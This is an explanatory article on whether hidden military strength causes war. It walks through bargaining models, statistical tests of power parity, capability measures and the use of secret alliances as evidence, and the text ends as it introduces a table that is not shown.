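# Does hidden military strength cause war? The quantitative evidence from secret alliances, uncertainty and the length of conflicts

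## The theory that hidden strength causes war, and why it is hard to test

The bargaining theory of war, from political science, explains war as a failed negotiation. Two states that want the same territory or influence could each get by agreement about what they expect to win by force, and both would avoid losing lives and money in a war. One branch of the theory attributes the failure to hidden strength, meaning that a state knows something about its own forces that its opponent does not, and has no believable way to share it. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973, before the theory was developed, that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), an article in the journal *International Organization*, gave the idea the form that later models start from.

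### Why a costly war needs explaining

A war ends in some division of whatever the two sides were fighting over. Both would have done better to accept that division at the start, and leaders know beforehand that fighting will bring losses. Fearon asked why states go to war anyway. A state's expectation of gain and the absence of a world government explain why force was an option, but not why the two sides failed to settle on terms they both preferred.

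In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they go to war instead, each pays $20 and has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player on average, so any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

The same holds in general. Let A win a war with probability *p*, and write *c*A and *c*B for the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. War is worth *p* − *c*A to A, so A prefers any larger share in peace. B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*B. The settlements between those two limits form the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs. Fearon's proof assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently; that leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a safe share of the same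 average value; and that the two sides can divide the prize. He doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. As late as 1898, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

### Two reasons why a deal can fail

Optimism can eliminate the bargaining range. If both players in the $100 example are certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split satisfies them both. Fearon thought this explanation was incomplete. Rational leaders with the same facts should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from private information, meaning something that one state knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and its opponent does not. Even then, both would gain by sharing this information, since a shared estimate would restore the bargaining range. A full explanation must therefore include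 what stops them from sharing it.

Fearon answers that states have reasons to mislead each other. A weak state can win better terms by exaggerating its strength, while a strong state may keep quiet because an opponent that knows its plans can prepare for them. A state's claims about its own strength are therefore hard to believe. If A offered more whenever B claimed to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim, and A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little. Costly actions such as mobilizing troops or building weapons are more convincing, because a weaker or less determined state might not want to copy them, but they can also cause the war they were meant to prevent.

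His main case of hidden strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan was better informed, because its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian forces in Northeast Asia and its leaders knew how ten years of reform and training had improved an army with little record in war. Russia made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria in the talks of 1903 because it believed Japan would not dare to fight. Japan had no good way to correct this mistake, since the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

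One case shows that the mechanism is possible, but Fearon himself doubted that it was common. He wrote that the theory of why states conceal their capabilities had yet to be worked out. He also noted that if secrets about capability often mattered, diplomatic records should show leaders concluding from an opponent's firmness that they were more likely to be defeated. He knew of no clear instance in any crisis, though leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggested that disagreements about power may come more often from bounded rationality, which is people's limited ability to work out what a complicated set of facts implies. His doubts complicate any attempt to test the theory with data on military strength.

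The rival explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Suppose both states know that A will soon be much stronger. A would promise to keep its later demands modest, but no court can enforce that promise, so B may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon's example is the German leaders of 1914, who feared the growth of Russian military power. Rising strength can thus lead to war whether or not anybody hides it, so a test of the private-information theory has to distinguish the two mechanisms.

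### A worked example

States A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. B would win a war with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and only B knows which it is. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A weak B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from fighting, so it accepts 30 or more. A strong B expects 60, so it accepts only 60 or more. A has no reason to offer anything but 30 or 60, because an offer in between gives a weak B more than it needs, and a strong B would still reject it.

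| A's offer | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's average if B is weak with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | B accepts and A keeps 70 | B fights and A expects 20 | 60 |
| 60 | B accepts and A keeps 40 | B accepts and A keeps 40 | 40 |

If *w* is the probability, in A's estimate, that B is weak, the low offer gives A an average of 70*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 + 50*w*. The high offer gives A 40 for certain, so A does better by offering only 30 whenever *w* is above 0.4. At *w* = 0.8 the low offer gives A 60 on average, and A makes it knowing that B may be strong. If A's estimate is accurate, war follows in 20 percent of cases, always against the strong type, and each war destroys 20 that the two states could have shared. Neither side has made a mistake in reasoning.

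*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) gives the general rule for this two-type model. A makes the low offer when the probability it assigns to B being strong is below a cut-off. That cut-off is the gap between the strong and weak types' chances of winning, divided by the sum of that gap and the two sides' costs. Here it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, which is the same cut-off as *w* = 0.4.

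The rule also implies that A risks the low offer under a wider range of beliefs when the strong type has more strength to hide. If the strong type's chance of winning were 0.45, barely above the weak type's, A would risk the low offer only when *w* exceeded 0.8. If that chance were 0.9, A would risk it whenever *w* exceeded about 0.29.

If A could see that B was strong, it would offer 60 and B would accept. When B's strength is hidden, A may offer less, and B will refuse. This leads to a testable prediction that, for a given level of visible strength, conflict should become more likely as an opponent's hidden strength grows. The prediction fails if A thinks the chance that B is strong is above 0.6, because A then always offers 60 and there is no war, whatever B is hiding.

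### Private information, mutual optimism and outcome uncertainty

Statistical studies of "uncertainty" and war measure several different things. In the example, B has private information because only B knows its own type. The information would no longer be private if B could prove its strength to A.

Mutual optimism means that the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than one. With *w* = 0.8, A puts its chance of victory at 0.54, the weighted average of 0.6 against a weak opponent and 0.3 against a strong one. A strong B puts its own chance at 0.7, so the two estimates add up to 1.24. If B is weak, the sum is only 0.94, and B accepts the offer. Mutual optimism is different from private information, because national pride or wishful thinking can produce it without any secrets.

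Outcome uncertainty is how unpredictable the result of a war is to everyone, even when both sides know the same facts. Suppose both states know that each would win with probability 0.5. Nobody can predict the winner, but war is worth 40 to each of them, so any split between 40 and 60 keeps the peace. Now suppose B would win with probability 0.75 if weak and 0.95 if strong. The outcome is fairly easy to predict because B is the clear favourite either way. But A still makes the low offer whenever it thinks B is more likely weak than strong, and a strong B fights. In this model, then, an unpredictable outcome does not make war more likely unless one side also has private information. A study that uses outcome uncertainty as a proxy for private information, which cannot be observed, needs a separate argument that the two are correlated.

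Political scientists disagree about whether mutual optimism can lead rational states to war. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in 2007 that it cannot. War never happens in their models, because it needs the consent of both sides and either side can always choose a peaceful settlement instead. Slantchev and Tarar objected that such rules let one state impose peace on an opponent who prefers to fight. In their own model, war occurs exactly when B is strong and A is confident enough of facing a weak B to make the low offer, and they call that combination mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that A's confidence in that model is about whether B will accept an offer, and that optimism can only be mutual if both sides hold private information. For bargaining models they also set a stricter test, under which two states are mutually optimistic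 only if the values they put on war add up to more than the whole prize. At *w* = 0.8, A expects 44 from war and a strong B expects 60, which makes 104 and meets the arithmetic of the stricter test. At *w* = 0.5, A still makes the low offer and a strong B still fights, but the two values add up to only 95, so war breaks out although some split would have satisfied both. Both accounts allow private information about strength to lead to war, but Fey and Ramsay deny that the optimism has to be on both sides.

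### What the opponent cannot see, the researcher usually cannot see either

The prediction is hard to test because the strength it concerns is secret. If B hides strength from A's intelligence service, scholars generally cannot see it either. Scholars can look up the sizes of armies and budgets, but A's government could usually find out those figures too and would have allowed for them in its offer.

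Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, made this into a general argument. The error term is the part of a statistical model that covers whatever the measured variables do not explain. Gartzke reasoned that A builds everything it knows about B into its offer, so those facts change the terms of the deal and give no reason for war. What A does not know cannot influence the offer. If A is rational, its estimates are also right on average, because a state that regularly underrated its opponents would do better to change its beliefs. Whether a particular case ends in war or peace then depends on A's error in that case, which is random as far as A can tell. Gartzke compared such a state to an archer who corrects for everything he has learned from experience but still does not land every arrow in the same spot.

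Gartzke concluded that scholars may learn to predict which pairs of states are likely to have a crisis, but that their forecasts of which crises become wars will be about as accurate as a coin toss. The problem is worst for case studies. If hidden information sometimes ends in war and sometimes in peace, a single case cannot confirm or refute the theory, whichever way it ended. He therefore thought that only large samples that include peaceful cases could test the theory.

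The argument applies to anyone who has only A's information. In the worked example, A cannot tell which of five opponents will fight, but someone who had read B's files could identify the right one every time. Gartzke acknowledged that researchers can make progress where they know something about a state's capabilities or resolve that its opponents did not know at the time. The later discovery of secret alliances is one source of such information. He had two reservations. The first was that researchers may be tempted to infer from the fighting itself that a state must have been stronger or more determined than others believed, which makes the test circular. The second was that information the participants lacked can predict their decisions without explaining them. This second reservation seems too strong, because B did know its own strength, even though A did not, and B's refusal of the offer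 depended on it.

Gartzke thought the theory could also be tested by comparing pairs of states. Pairs that are consistently less certain about each other, or less able to send believable signals, should fight more often. Such a study can't predict which particular crisis will end in war, but researchers can do it without knowing what any state is hiding.

*Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003), published in *International Organization*, returned to the question of whether large samples can be used to test the theory. It reported a mistake in the formal proof of Gartzke's own 1999 article. In that proof, A made the offer that would just satisfy the average opponent, so half of all opponents fought.

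A direct calculation with the proof's own numbers gives a different result. The prize is $100, each side wins with probability 0.5, and war costs A $20. B's cost of war is private and equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50. By the logic of the proof, A demands $75, B refuses half the time, and A averages $52.50. A would do better to demand $65. B would then refuse only 30 percent of the time, and A would average $54.50. If B's cost can be at most $25, A's best demand carries a 10 percent risk of war. If it can be at most $20 or less, the risk is zero. The theory therefore does not predict a fixed rate of war that could be checked against a sample, and a modest amount of private information may cause no wars at all.

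Coletta and Gartzke concluded that the private-information explanation would be harder to test on large samples than Gartzke had first thought. But such tests may be possible, because in the recalculated example the risk of war still rises as B has more to hide, and data could show that pattern.

### Dyad-years, capability scores and disputes

The usual unit in the statistical work is the dyad-year, which is one pair of states observed in one year. France and Germany in 1900 make one dyad-year, and the same pair in 1901 makes another. A world of 100 states contains 4,950 pairs, so each year of data adds 4,950 dyad-years.

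Nearly all of these pairs have nothing to fight over or no means of reaching each other. Beck, King and Zeng (2004) argue in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict* that the measured causes of conflict have tiny effects in the vast majority of cases. Many researchers therefore keep only the politically relevant dyads, pairs of states that are neighbours or include at least one major power. Gartzke's warning applies to both the full sample and the restricted one. A variable can look like a strong predictor of conflict because it identifies pairs that would never fight, yet be useless for predicting which of two tense borders will see a war.

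The standard measure of visible strength is the CINC score, a state's share of the world's military, industrial and demographic resources, such as soldiers, steel output and population. In a test of hidden strength, researchers can use the score to represent what an opponent could have known, and so compare states that looked equally strong from outside. It is a rough measure that leaves out training, war plans and the quality of intelligence, all of which Russia misjudged in 1904.

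The outcome in most of these studies is the militarized interstate dispute, or MID, an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A threat or a show of force in which nobody dies can count as a MID, while the usual definition of an interstate war requires at least 1,000 battle deaths. Only a small share of MIDs become wars. Researchers prefer to study MIDs because wars are too rare for much statistical analysis, but the wording of published work does not always distinguish between the two. *The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2012), for example, describes a rise in the number of "bilateral militarized conflicts".

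The difference between MIDs and wars matters more for the theory of hidden strength than for most others. Fearon listed troop mobilization among the costly signals a state can use to show that it is serious. A state that moves its army to the border may be revealing strength that its opponent had underrated, and the opponent may respond with a better offer. The episode counts as a MID in the data, even though the hidden information came out without a war. Private information could therefore produce many disputes but few wars, or many of both. A study that counts only MIDs cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

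## Equal power as a stand-in for uncertainty

Researchers can't see hidden strength, but they can study visible conditions under which it should matter more. In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) used power parity, a near-equal division of measured capabilities between two states. He argued that the gap between what each side knows is widest near parity, and his statistical analysis found that militarized conflict is more likely there. If he is right, researchers can study uncertainty using published figures on armies and industry.

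Two older theories had made opposite predictions about parity. Hans Morgenthau set out balance-of-power theory in 1948, arguing that equal strength keeps the peace because neither side can count on winning. A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in 1958, arguing that the danger is greatest when a rising state catches up with a dominant one. Reed agreed with Organski that parity is dangerous, but he attributed the danger to the uncertainty that goes with it.

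### From the ultimatum game to the balance of power

Reed's model, like the earlier worked example, is an ultimatum game, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The challenger makes the offer without knowing the defender's reservation value, the least that the defender would accept instead of fighting. That value depends on the defender's costs and on its chance of winning, and the challenger could be uncertain about either. Fey and Ramsay note that the uncertainty is about costs in Fearon's version of the game and about the probability of victory in Reed's. Reed's version is therefore the closer match to hidden military strength.

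A small change to the worked example shows what the argument needs. Instead of being either weak or strong, B now has a chance of winning that could lie anywhere in a range of width *W*, and A considers every value in the range equally likely. When A makes the best offer it can, the result is:

probability of war = 1 − (*c*A + *c*B) / *W*

The formula holds when *W* is larger than the two sides' combined costs. If *W* is smaller, A makes an offer that every type accepts. With combined costs of 0.2, the risk of war is 20 percent when *W* is 0.25 and 50 percent when *W* is 0.4.

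The formula does not include the middle of the range. If A thinks B's chance of winning is between 10 and 50 percent, the risk of war is the same as if A thinks it is between 40 and 80 percent. In this version of the game, the balance of power affects the risk of war only if it changes the width of the range. Equal power can therefore stand in for uncertainty only if the range is widest near parity.

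There is a reasonable argument that equal power can stand in for uncertainty. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined forces. A has 100 units, and its estimate of B's forces could be wrong by 20 percent in either direction. The table gives the risk of war if the combined costs of war are 0.05 and A again treats every chance of winning in the range as equally likely.

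| B's visible forces | B's possible chance of winning | Width of the range | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.4% to 54.5% | 10.1 points | 50.5% |
| 50 | 28.6% to 37.5% | 8.9 points | 44.0% |
| 20 | 13.8% to 19.4% | 5.6 points | 10.1% |
| 10 | 7.4% to 10.7% | 3.3 points | 0% |

If A misjudges an equal opponent's strength by 20 percent, the error can change A's view of who will probably win, but the same error hardly matters when the opponent is a tenth of A's size.

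But the table assumes that A knows every opponent equally well. A large state may have made little effort to study a small one. If A's estimate of the opponent with 20 units could be wrong by 50 percent, that opponent's chance of winning could be anywhere from 9 to 23 percent, a wider range than at parity. A secret weapon that raised B's chance of winning by 15 points against any opponent would also create no more uncertainty at parity than elsewhere. Fearon's main historical case fits the parity argument poorly, because Russian leaders in 1904 were badly informed about an opponent they thought much weaker.

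### A statistical model in which the error varies

Reed's statistical model is a variant of the probit, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. An ordinary probit gives each dyad-year a score based on measured facts, such as whether the two states are neighbours or democracies. It adds a random error to the score, and conflict occurs if the total is above zero. The error has the same typical size for every pair. A pair with a score of −2.5 ends up in conflict only if the error is above 2.5, so its risk is about 0.6 percent a year.

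In the variant, called a heteroskedastic probit, the typical size of the error can differ between pairs:

probability of conflict = Φ(score / σ), where σ = exp(γ × parity)

Φ is the function that turns a score into a probability, using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. σ is the size of the error. The coefficient γ matters for Reed's argument because a positive value means that the error is larger for pairs near parity. Reed cites Michael Alvarez and John Brehm, who built a model of this kind in 1995 to study Americans' ambivalence about abortion. People with conflicting values give answers that are harder to predict, which appears in the model as a larger error.

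The method suits Gartzke's argument that the error term contains what decides between war and peace. A variance model tests whether the error is larger in some circumstances than in others, without having to predict which pair of equally powerful states will fight.

Conflict is rare, so nearly all pairs of states have scores far below zero. A larger error raises the risk of conflict by making it more likely that a pair's score will rise above zero. But parity could also raise the score itself, for example by giving equal states more to quarrel about. The next table compares the two effects for three pairs of states.

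| Score | Risk of conflict | Risk if the error is 25% larger | Risk if the score is 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 0.02% | 0.26% | 0.13% |
| −2.5 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| −1.5 | 6.7% | 11.5% | 15.9% |

The two effects are identical for the pair in the middle row, so a researcher can separate them only by comparing pairs with different scores. Compared with a higher score, a larger error matters more for the safest pairs and less for the most dangerous ones. This comparison relies on the bell-shaped curve being right at its far end, where there are few conflicts to check it against. If the true curve has a different shape, an ordinary effect of parity on conflict can look like an effect on uncertainty.

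In the ultimatum game, the error measures A's uncertainty about B, but in the probit it measures the researcher's uncertainty about both states, including many things that A and B knew. Suppose that half of all equal pairs have a disputed border and that the researcher has no data on borders. The pairs with a disputed border have a true score of −1.5, and the others have −3. Their average risk of conflict is 3.4 percent. If every pair had the average score of −2.25, the risk would be only 1.2 percent. A variance model fitted to these data could therefore find a larger error among equal pairs even if no state had hidden anything.

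### Democratic allies and the effect of parity

If parity works through uncertainty, it should matter less when something else reduces that uncertainty. Justin Conrad tested this with democratic alliances, using the same variance approach as Reed, and found that democratic allies offset the effect of parity.

This supports Reed's interpretation more than another positive coefficient on parity would. Democracies debate defence budgets and treaty commitments in public, so opponents should more easily judge how much help a democratic ally can and will give. If parity were dangerous only because equal states have more to fight over, better information about allies should make little difference.

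But allies also add strength. Suppose two states each have 2 percent of the world's capabilities, and one of them gains an ally that has 10 percent. A study that compares only the two original states still records parity, but if the ally fights, the real balance is 12 to 2. The opponent may then back down because it expects to lose, even if its uncertainty has not changed. An ally may also restrain its partner or mediate. Conrad's finding is evidence about private information only to the extent that democratic allies have effects beyond the forces they add and the pressure they can put on their partners.

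### Other reasons why equal states might fight

Parity is also associated with outcome uncertainty. If measured capabilities were a good guide to who would win, nobody could predict the result of a war between equal states. In the bargaining model, this unpredictability alone does not make war more likely. A study that uses parity as a stand-in for private information may therefore confuse private information with outcome uncertainty, which need not have the same effect. Later work that measured outcome uncertainty directly found that it is associated with less conflict. Research that uses parity to explain how long wars last has the same problem.

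Shifting power is another possible explanation. When a weaker state overtakes a stronger one, the two must be equal at some point. The declining state cannot trust the rising state's promises, and this commitment problem could produce more conflict near parity even if both sides had identical information. A test of Reed's explanation therefore has to compare equal pairs whose relative power is stable with equal pairs whose relative power is changing quickly.

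Douglas Gibler argued in 2017 that the connection between parity and conflict comes from the way states developed. Neighbouring states that become independent under similar conditions often start with similar resources, and they may also start with unsettled borders. The republics that replaced Spanish rule in South America, for example, spent much of the nineteenth century disputing their boundaries. Relative power usually changes slowly, so such neighbours can remain roughly equal for decades while they quarrel over territory.

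Gibler therefore looked at the conditions under which states entered the international system. Once he accounted for them, equal power no longer predicted conflict. He argues that equal power and conflict have a common origin and that neither causes the other.

His result is a serious problem for using parity as a proxy for private information, because it removes the reason for treating the extra conflict among equal states as evidence of hidden strength. Controlling for whether two states share a border would not solve this, since it would not distinguish old neighbours with a settled border from new neighbours without one. Private information could still be a cause of war, because states with an unsettled border can also misjudge each other's strength.

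### Equal scores do not mean equal chances

All these arguments hold only if researchers can identify which states are equally strong. The usual measure is the capability ratio, which compares two states' CINC scores. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting who wins militarized disputes.

Part of the problem is that CINC is a simple average of a state's shares of six world totals. The two imaginary states below have the same score.

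| Share of world total | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 8% | 2% |
| Military spending | 2% | 9% |
| Iron and steel | 1% | 7% |
| Energy use | 1% | 7% |
| Population | 10% | 2% |
| Urban population | 8% | 3% |
| CINC score | 5% | 5% |

X and Y are equal by the capability ratio, though Y has far more industry and spends over four times as much on its forces. The ratio can also change even if neither state does. If a populous country with little industry becomes independent and enters the data, other states' shares of world population fall, while their shares of steel hardly change. X's score would then fall more than Y's, because it depends more on population.

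Carroll and Kenkel used the same underlying data to build a better measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* explains that they entered each component of CINC as a separate predictor of victory and used an ensemble, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of several models. The ensemble estimates from the data how much each component matters. The DOE score is the probability that one state would defeat another if they fought. Carroll and Kenkel report that it predicts dispute outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio does.

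Other scholars have changed the data rather than the method for combining them. The same textbook chapter describes surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. This measure is a country's total output minus what its people need for bare subsistence. A large, poor population raises a state's CINC score but adds little to its surplus domestic product, because most of what those people produce goes to keeping them alive.

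Hidden strength may explain some of the capability ratio's failure to predict winners. In the earlier worked example, B fights only if it is strong. Among states that look weak, those that fight should therefore be stronger on average than their visible forces suggest, which makes visible forces a worse guide to the winner. But the DOE score also uses only visible data and predicts much better than the ratio. This means that much of the ratio's failure comes from how it adds up its components rather than from hidden strength.

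Reed may still be right, even though the capability ratio is a poor measure of parity. Random errors in the ratio would usually make a real effect look smaller than it is. But the errors in the example of X and Y are not random, because they depend on population and industry, which can themselves affect conflict.

The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusions. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by Reed and several colleagues of how the risk of conflict depends on the distribution of power and benefits, where benefits are what each state gets from the existing arrangement. Using DOE scores, they found, contrary to the original study, that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits least has most of the power. Such a state has an obvious reason to demand more, even if neither side is hiding its strength. The finding is not a direct test of Reed's 2003 model,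 but it does suggest that conflict is most likely when power is unequal.

Carroll and Kenkel also replaced the standard measure in 18 other studies that used power as a control variable. The models then usually fitted better, both on the data used to estimate them and on data held back as a check. The capability ratio is therefore a weak control as well as a weak proxy. A study of hidden strength that uses it to control for visible strength may not remove all the visible differences, and may attribute their effect to secrets.

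Even with better scores, parity would not measure private information. A DOE score near 50 percent indicates outcome uncertainty, meaning that the winner is hard to predict from public facts. The score is also based on disputes that took place, so applying it to states that never fought assumes that their disputes would have gone the same way.

### What a positive parity coefficient can show

A positive coefficient on equal power in the part of the model that sets the score means that equal pairs have more conflict than otherwise similar unequal pairs. In the part that sets the size of the error, it means that the model predicts conflict less well for equal pairs. Either result is evidence against the idea that equal power keeps the peace, as long as the measure of power is sound and the model accounts for the states' histories. Reed cites the coding rules for MIDs, so his result is better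 evidence about disputes than about wars.

Neither coefficient can show that a state knew something its opponent did not, because both sides can see that they are roughly equal and allow for it when they bargain. At most, parity identifies situations where a secret of a given size would matter more. To test whether secrets cause conflict, a researcher has to compare states that looked equally strong to their opponents but hid different amounts of strength.

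## Secret alliances as a measure of hidden strength

Such a comparison needs a kind of strength that opponents could not see at the time but researchers can see now. *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (Bas and Schub 2016, *International Studies Quarterly*) uses secret alliances. If B has a secret ally, A makes its offer without knowing that the ally's forces may fight for B. When the archives open decades later, researchers can look up who had promised to help whom.

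In the earlier worked example, B's secret was the quality of its own forces. In Bas and Schub's theory, the two sides disagree about the balance of power because each has private information about which other states would join it in a dispute. A state is optimistic when its secret allies are more numerous or more powerful than its opponent expects.

Using secret alliances to measure hidden strength avoids the circular reasoning that Gartzke warned about, in which a researcher infers hidden strength from the fighting itself. A researcher can record a treaty's date and text without knowing whether the signatories later fought anyone. The records also show secret allies in years of peace, which a fair test needs. Bas and Schub describe their work as the first systematic test of mutual optimism to assess a state's secret capabilities directly, and report that hidden allies make conflict more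 likely.

### Thirty-six secret pacts

The treaties come from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which Leeds, Ritter and colleagues (2002) introduced with data for 1815 to 1944, and which later versions extend to 2018. The Quality of Government (QoG) Institute, which redistributes the data, defines an alliance as a formal agreement among independent states to cooperate militarily in a potential or actual conflict. In its definitions, a member has a defensive obligation if it promises active military support when someone attacks an ally's territory or sovereignty. It has an offensive obligation if it promises such support under any other conditions, even if the purpose is to preserve the status quo.

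ATOP also includes promises to stay neutral, to consult or not to attack each other. Bas and Schub kept only offensive and defensive pacts, in which one state promises to add its forces to another's. They counted a pact as secret only if all of its articles were secret. They found 36 such pacts between 1815 and 1956, over 20 percent of all offensive and defensive alliances in that period. The secret pacts lasted almost 10 years on average, so a typical one could have affected many disputes.

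The political scientist Raymond Kuo found in *Secrecy among Friends* (2020) that more than 80 percent of alliance ties between 1870 and 1916 were partly or completely secret, and that secret military treaties were nearly nonexistent at other times. He counted ties between pairs of states and included treaties with only some secret articles, so his figure is not directly comparable with Bas and Schub's 20 percent. But it suggests that most of the useful variation comes from less than half a century, when a few European governments dominated alliance politics. Comparing states with and without secret allies therefore partly means comparing that period with the rest of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

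*The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith 2025) gives two reasons why secret alliances died out after the Second World War. The division of the world into two blocs left less doubt about who was on which side, and nuclear weapons made public alliances much better at deterring attack. Since secret alliances had almost disappeared by the Cold War, a sample that stops in 1956 probably leaves out few of them.

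### When a secret ally is like a secret weapon

The bargaining theory is about a state's own hidden strength, and an ally's army is not quite the same thing. Bas and Schub argue that a secret ally is comparable to a secret weapon if opponents do not know about it, the state has a reason to hide it, and the state expects to be able to use it.

The evidence that opponents did not know about secret alliances comes mainly from the treaties themselves, since outsiders could not read a pact whose articles were all secret. In 1887 Germany and Russia signed the Reinsurance Treaty, in which each promised to stay neutral in most wars involving the other. According to German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), a collection of translated sources, nobody revealed the treaty's "strictly secret protocol" until the First World War. The treaty is an example of lasting secrecy, but it mostly promised neutrality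 rather than additional forces. The public also did not learn the wording of many of Austria-Hungary's treaties until after that war.

Fearon's argument about why states do not simply share what they know implies that a state needs a reason to hide an ally. A state benefits from secrecy if an opponent who learned of the pact could look for allies of its own, move troops to a second border or attack before the ally was ready. But a secret alliance cannot deter an attack as a public one can. Bils and Smith treat this as the central puzzle. They answer that an alliance reveals whose side a state is on as well as adding up forces, so a government may learn from a new treaty that a country it thought friendly is an enemy. In their formal model, states choose secret alliances when there is enough uncertainty about who sides with whom.

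This supports the claim that states had a strategic reason for secrecy, but it weakens the comparison between a secret alliance and a secret weapon. A government that discovers an opponent's secret weapon learns only that the opponent is stronger, while one that discovers a secret alliance also learns that a third state is hostile. A secret alliance therefore hides both strength and intentions, and either could explain a link between secret allies and conflict.

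Kuo's explanation is further from Fearon's because it attributes secrecy to relations between allies. If a state has a secret pact with one partner and then signs a public treaty with another, the first partner will suspect that it is now the less important ally. Allies therefore press each other to keep later pacts secret too. Kuo's statistical tests support this, since states that had already joined secret pacts were more likely to choose secrecy again. An alliance kept secret for this reason still hides forces from opponents, but the government may not have hidden it to gain a bargaining advantage over them.

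Matthew Millard, another political scientist, connects secrecy more directly with plans for war. In *Secret Alliances*, he suggests that two states form a secret alliance when their bargaining with a third state, the target, has broken down. One of his cases is the plan that Britain, France and Israel made for the Suez war of 1956. His account also fits the secret treaties between France and Sardinia and between Italy and Prussia, which the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online lists among the crucial alliances of the mid-nineteenth century. Both treaties were aimed at Austria, and war followed within months, in 1859 and 1866. A researcher can code such a treaty without looking at the war that followed, but its signatories may have written it because they already expected that war.

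The last condition is that the state expects its ally to fight, since a promise it did not believe would not make it more demanding. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared allies' behaviour with their treaty obligations and found that nearly 75 percent of alliances were honoured. Earlier research had put the chance that an ally would join a war at only about 25 percent, but they argued that it ignored what the treaties said. A state that has promised only to consult its partner does not break its promise by staying out of a war, nor does a state that has promised help only against a different enemy.

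Later estimates are lower. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, extended the data to 2003 and found a fulfilment rate of 50 percent, which differed sharply before and after 1945. Their rate for defence pacts alone was 41 percent, as Storm (2023) reports in *Measuring alliance reliability*. Most recently, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances tested in war over two centuries. They also find lower reliability after the Second World War, although the low figure for multilateral alliances is due to a small number of closely related cases. Most of Bas and Schub's period falls before 1945, so the higher rates from those years are more relevant to their study.

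These rates are for alliances in general, and secret ones may be less reliable. A state that abandons a secret ally does less damage to its reputation, because few others know about the promise. Kuo notes that a state with a secret partner usually cannot tell whether that partner has made conflicting promises to others. Millard lists conflicting military commitments, changes of leadership and changes in the security environment among the reasons states break secret pacts.

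However, Storm points out that the general rates count only alliances that faced a war, which leaves out those reliable enough to deter one. The rates may therefore understate how reliable public alliances are. This correction does not apply to secret pacts, because an alliance cannot deter an opponent who does not know about it.

### From secret allies to chances of winning

Bas and Schub turn these alliances into a number by estimating what each side would think its chance of winning was. They start with a simple rule, under which a state's chance equals its side's share of all the capabilities in the fight. "Public A" stands for the capabilities of A and its known allies, and "secret A" for those of A's secret allies. Each state knows its own secret allies but not its opponent's:

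pA = (public A + secret A) / (public A + secret A + public B)

pB = (public B + secret B) / (public B + secret B + public A)

If neither side has a secret ally, the two estimates add up to one. If either side has a secret ally of any size, they add up to more than one, which is mutual optimism.

This version assumes that governments never suspect a secret alliance, which is hard to believe of any foreign ministry in 1900. It also conflicts with Gartzke's point that a rational state allows for what it cannot see. Bas and Schub therefore add a prior, an allowance that each state makes for hidden allies before it has any evidence about them:

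pA = (public A + secret A) / (public A + secret A + public B + φ × uncommitted)

"Uncommitted" stands for the capabilities of all states that, as far as A knows, have not taken a side. φ (phi) is the share of these capabilities that A expects to be secretly on B's side. Bas and Schub set it at 2.8 percent, the rate they observed in their data. B's estimate has the same form. They counted an observation as mutual optimism if the two estimates summed to more than one, which was true of 8.1 percent of their observations.

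Suppose A and B each have capabilities of 0.10, and uncommitted states have 0.60. Only the proportions matter, so the figures need not add up to one. A allows for 0.028 × 0.60 = 0.0168 of hidden help for B. A therefore estimates its own chance of winning at 0.10 / 0.2168, or about 0.46. If neither side has a secret ally, B makes the same calculation, and the two estimates add up to about 0.92. Both states are slightly too pessimistic, because each allows for an ally that the other does not have.

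If B has a secret ally with capabilities of 0.05, A's estimate stays at 0.46. B knows that its side has 0.15 and that only 0.55 is still uncommitted, so it puts its own chance at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.0154), or about 0.57. The two estimates add up to about 1.03. The table shows the result for allies of different sizes.

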